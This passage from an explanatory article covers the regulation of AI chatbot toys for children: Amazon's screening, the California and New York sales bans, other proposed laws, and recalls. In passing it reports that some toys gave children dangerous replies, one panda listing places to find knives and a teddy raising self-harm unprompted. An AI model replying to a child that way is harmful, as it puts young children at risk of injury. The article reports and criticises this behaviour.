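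| An experience suitable for children | The result of the seller's own tests, with the details (measured claim) | That every reply suits a child |

Only the last requirement concerns what the toy says, and Amazon hasn't published a pass mark for it. Franz told Giella that it "remains unclear" how Amazon will approve toys in future, and asked Amazon to make the process public and involve child development experts.

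In its screened categories, Amazon may require a merchant to buy extra liability insurance, send the product to an outside laboratory, or test it on an ongoing basis, depending on the product. Insurance helps to pay a family after an injury but gives parents no information about an AI toy's replies. A single laboratory test suits a life jacket, because its buoyancy should not change within a few months, but a toy whose model can change after the sale needs ongoing testing.

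Amazon also mentions approving brands in its statement. A brand that passed in December could switch model providers in February and still be approved. If a toy maker advertised its bear as "Amazon-approved", parents would probably think Amazon had tested the bear they were buying. The toy maker would do better to state which requirements it met and when.

### California and New York

Two states have gone further than the retailers and banned the sales for a few years. California's law, Senate Bill 867, passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate without opposition, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law the day after the coalition sent its letter.

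| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 10, 2026 | November 24, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |
| Lasts | Four years, to January 1, 2031 | Five years |
| Toys covered | Those for children under 16 | Those for children 12 and younger |
| Who enforces it | People injured by a violation, through lawsuits | The state attorney general |
| What a violator faces | A court order to stop, damages and legal fees | A court order to stop and up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

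The California ban covers making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, and possessing one with intent to sell it. A shop that still has these toys for sale on January 1 will therefore be breaking the law. Read literally, the ban also applies to a parent who sells a used one. Parents may keep the toys they own, and the ban doesn't require the manufacturer to switch off the service they run on.

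Violations carry the same civil liability as under SB 243, California's existing law on chatbot operators, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The California Senate Appropriations Committee expected the extra lawsuits to raise court costs (*SB 867 (Padilla)*, 2026).

Whether a toy is covered depends largely on the definition of a companion chatbot. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), a companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. A toy that speaks only prewritten lines probably falls outside that definition. A toy maker might also argue that a bear that forgets everything between chats can't sustain a relationship, but a court could find that it can because the child remembers the bear.

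The law exempts customer service bots, as well as video game characters that can discuss only the game and can't talk about subjects such as self-harm or sex. It also exempts stand-alone voice assistants, provided they don't sustain a relationship with the user and aren't likely to provoke an emotional response. A smart speaker can qualify for this exemption, but a plush rabbit running the same software probably wouldn't.

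Legislators changed the definition of a toy as the bill progressed. An early version covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children under 18. The final version covers products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. The word "marketed" matters for the listings with contradictory ages that the coalition found, because a seller can't easily claim that a toy is for older teenagers when the listing's title says "for kids 3+".

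New York's attorney general may be unable to enforce the state's ban on selling chatbot toys against some shops. The ban applies to anyone who sells such a toy, but *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) lets the attorney general sue only an "operator", meaning a business that "operates or provides" the AI companion in the toy. A toy maker clearly qualifies, but a shop that only resells the finished toy could argue that it doesn't. Where the attorney general can sue, the state doesn't have to prove that the toy injured anyone.

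A company can still sell robots in both states if it leaves out the companion chatbot. The Miko 3 can run with its chatbot turned off, and a version built without one could offer games and recorded stories. Miko told Giella it was working to comply with the state laws.

### Congress, other states and Britain

Giella reports that Pennsylvania's House has a bill for a three-year pause. A Maryland bill to regulate AI toys died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to ban chatbots in children's toys nationwide.

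The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is broader. It would require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages and would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about teenagers on apps such as Character.AI, but the ban would seem to cover a plush AI companion for four-year-olds too. Age checks would not help its maker, because every child the toy is meant for is too young.

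In Britain, the House of Lords discussed AI toys in late October 2026, and 52 MPs and peers have called for them to be withdrawn. Constantin reports that a BBC investigation found an AI teddy sold for three-year-olds had brought up self-harm unprompted. The government has consulted on toy safety and on what online marketplaces should have to do. J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children told Giella that ministers have "the power to act" but haven't used it. Wright may have meant the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets ministers write new safety rules for products and for the marketplaces that sell them.

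### Should sellers have to prove safety first?

In its fact sheet for the California bill, the bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now (2026), calls existing toy rules outdated and argues that companies shouldn't use children as test subjects for new products. According to Verghese, the coalition argues that companies should prove the toys safe before selling them, instead of withdrawing them "one at a time after harm is found".

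This argument suits AI toys better than most products. Parents can't test a bear's conversation in the shop the way they can check that its eyes are firmly attached, and the manufacturer can change how it talks overnight. If a chatbot friend does affect a child's development, the effects may take years to show, so waiting for proof would leave today's three-year-olds exposed to any harm in the meantime.

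Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) opposes the bill. It supports the aim of protecting children but argues that the bill is overly broad, would deny children potentially useful technology and would discourage investment. The California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California also opposed the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 867 (Padilla)*.

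Toy makers can add that a category-wide ban removes careful companies along with careless ones. Amazon delisted both Miko, whose robot refused to answer most of the dangerous questions in PIRG's first test, and GoLabs, whose panda listed ten places to look for knives. If both companies lose their sales, neither has much reason to pay for better safeguards. Families who still want a talking toy may then order one from an overseas website, where no American retailer screens the products, or hand the child a phone with a general-purpose chatbot.

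The risk from unvetted sellers is real, but the open marketplace wasn't keeping them out either. Most of the AI toys the coalition found on Amazon came from little-known third-party vendors. If the whole category is banned, a marketplace at least doesn't have to work out whether each relisted toy is one it already removed. The point about incentives is harder to answer, because a company with a good test record gets no benefit from it in California until 2031.

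The pause seems justified for toys aimed at small children, because manufacturers currently have no agreed test for proving a toy safe. But the pause is useful only if somebody develops one. Children Now describes the four years as time to modernize the rules, yet the section that SB 867 adds to California law contains only the ban and its end date, and doesn't direct any agency to develop a standard. If nobody does, legislators will face the same question when the ban expires in 2031.

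Whoever writes the test will have to choose a pass mark, because no amount of testing can show that a toy will never say anything harmful. Toy law already accepts limits above zero, such as the federal limit of 100 parts per million of lead in the materials of a children's product. A conversation standard could likewise set a maximum share of long conversations in which a toy may fail, with a much lower limit for replies that could get a child hurt. It would also have to require retesting when the model changes.

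### The bears already at home

When a shop delists a toy, it stops selling it, but the units already sold keep working. Brinsa points out that neither Amazon nor eBay has said what will happen to those. Both companies know who bought the toys through their sites and could email every buyer a warning at almost no cost.

A recall would do more, usually offering owners a repair, a replacement or a refund. In the United States, a company that learns its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours. The CPSC is not known to have recalled a toy over what the toy said, and a manufacturer might dispute that a bad reply is a defect. If the commission did act, it could ask the manufacturer to switch off the chat in every toy at once, a remedy that doesn't exist for a choking hazard.

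In July 2024, the CPSC decided that Amazon counts as a distributor of goods it stores and ships for other sellers, and so must help recall them. The case concerned products such as faulty carbon monoxide detectors and flammable children's sleepwear. Amazon sued over the decision in 2025. Amazon's responsibility for recalls matters for AI toys because a little-known vendor may have vanished by the time a parent asks for a refund.

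The toy could also stop working without a recall. A small company that has just lost its sales on Amazon and eBay may soon be unable to pay for its servers and AI model, and a $99 bear that depends on them would then stop talking.

A toy maker can prepare for a ban or withdrawal by promising customers, "If a regulator bans this toy, or a major retailer withdraws it over safety, we will email every registered owner within three days and refund anyone who asks within a year." The company can keep that promise without predicting the model's replies, but it will need money for refunds just after its sales have stopped. It could put part of the price of each toy into a separate account from the first sale.
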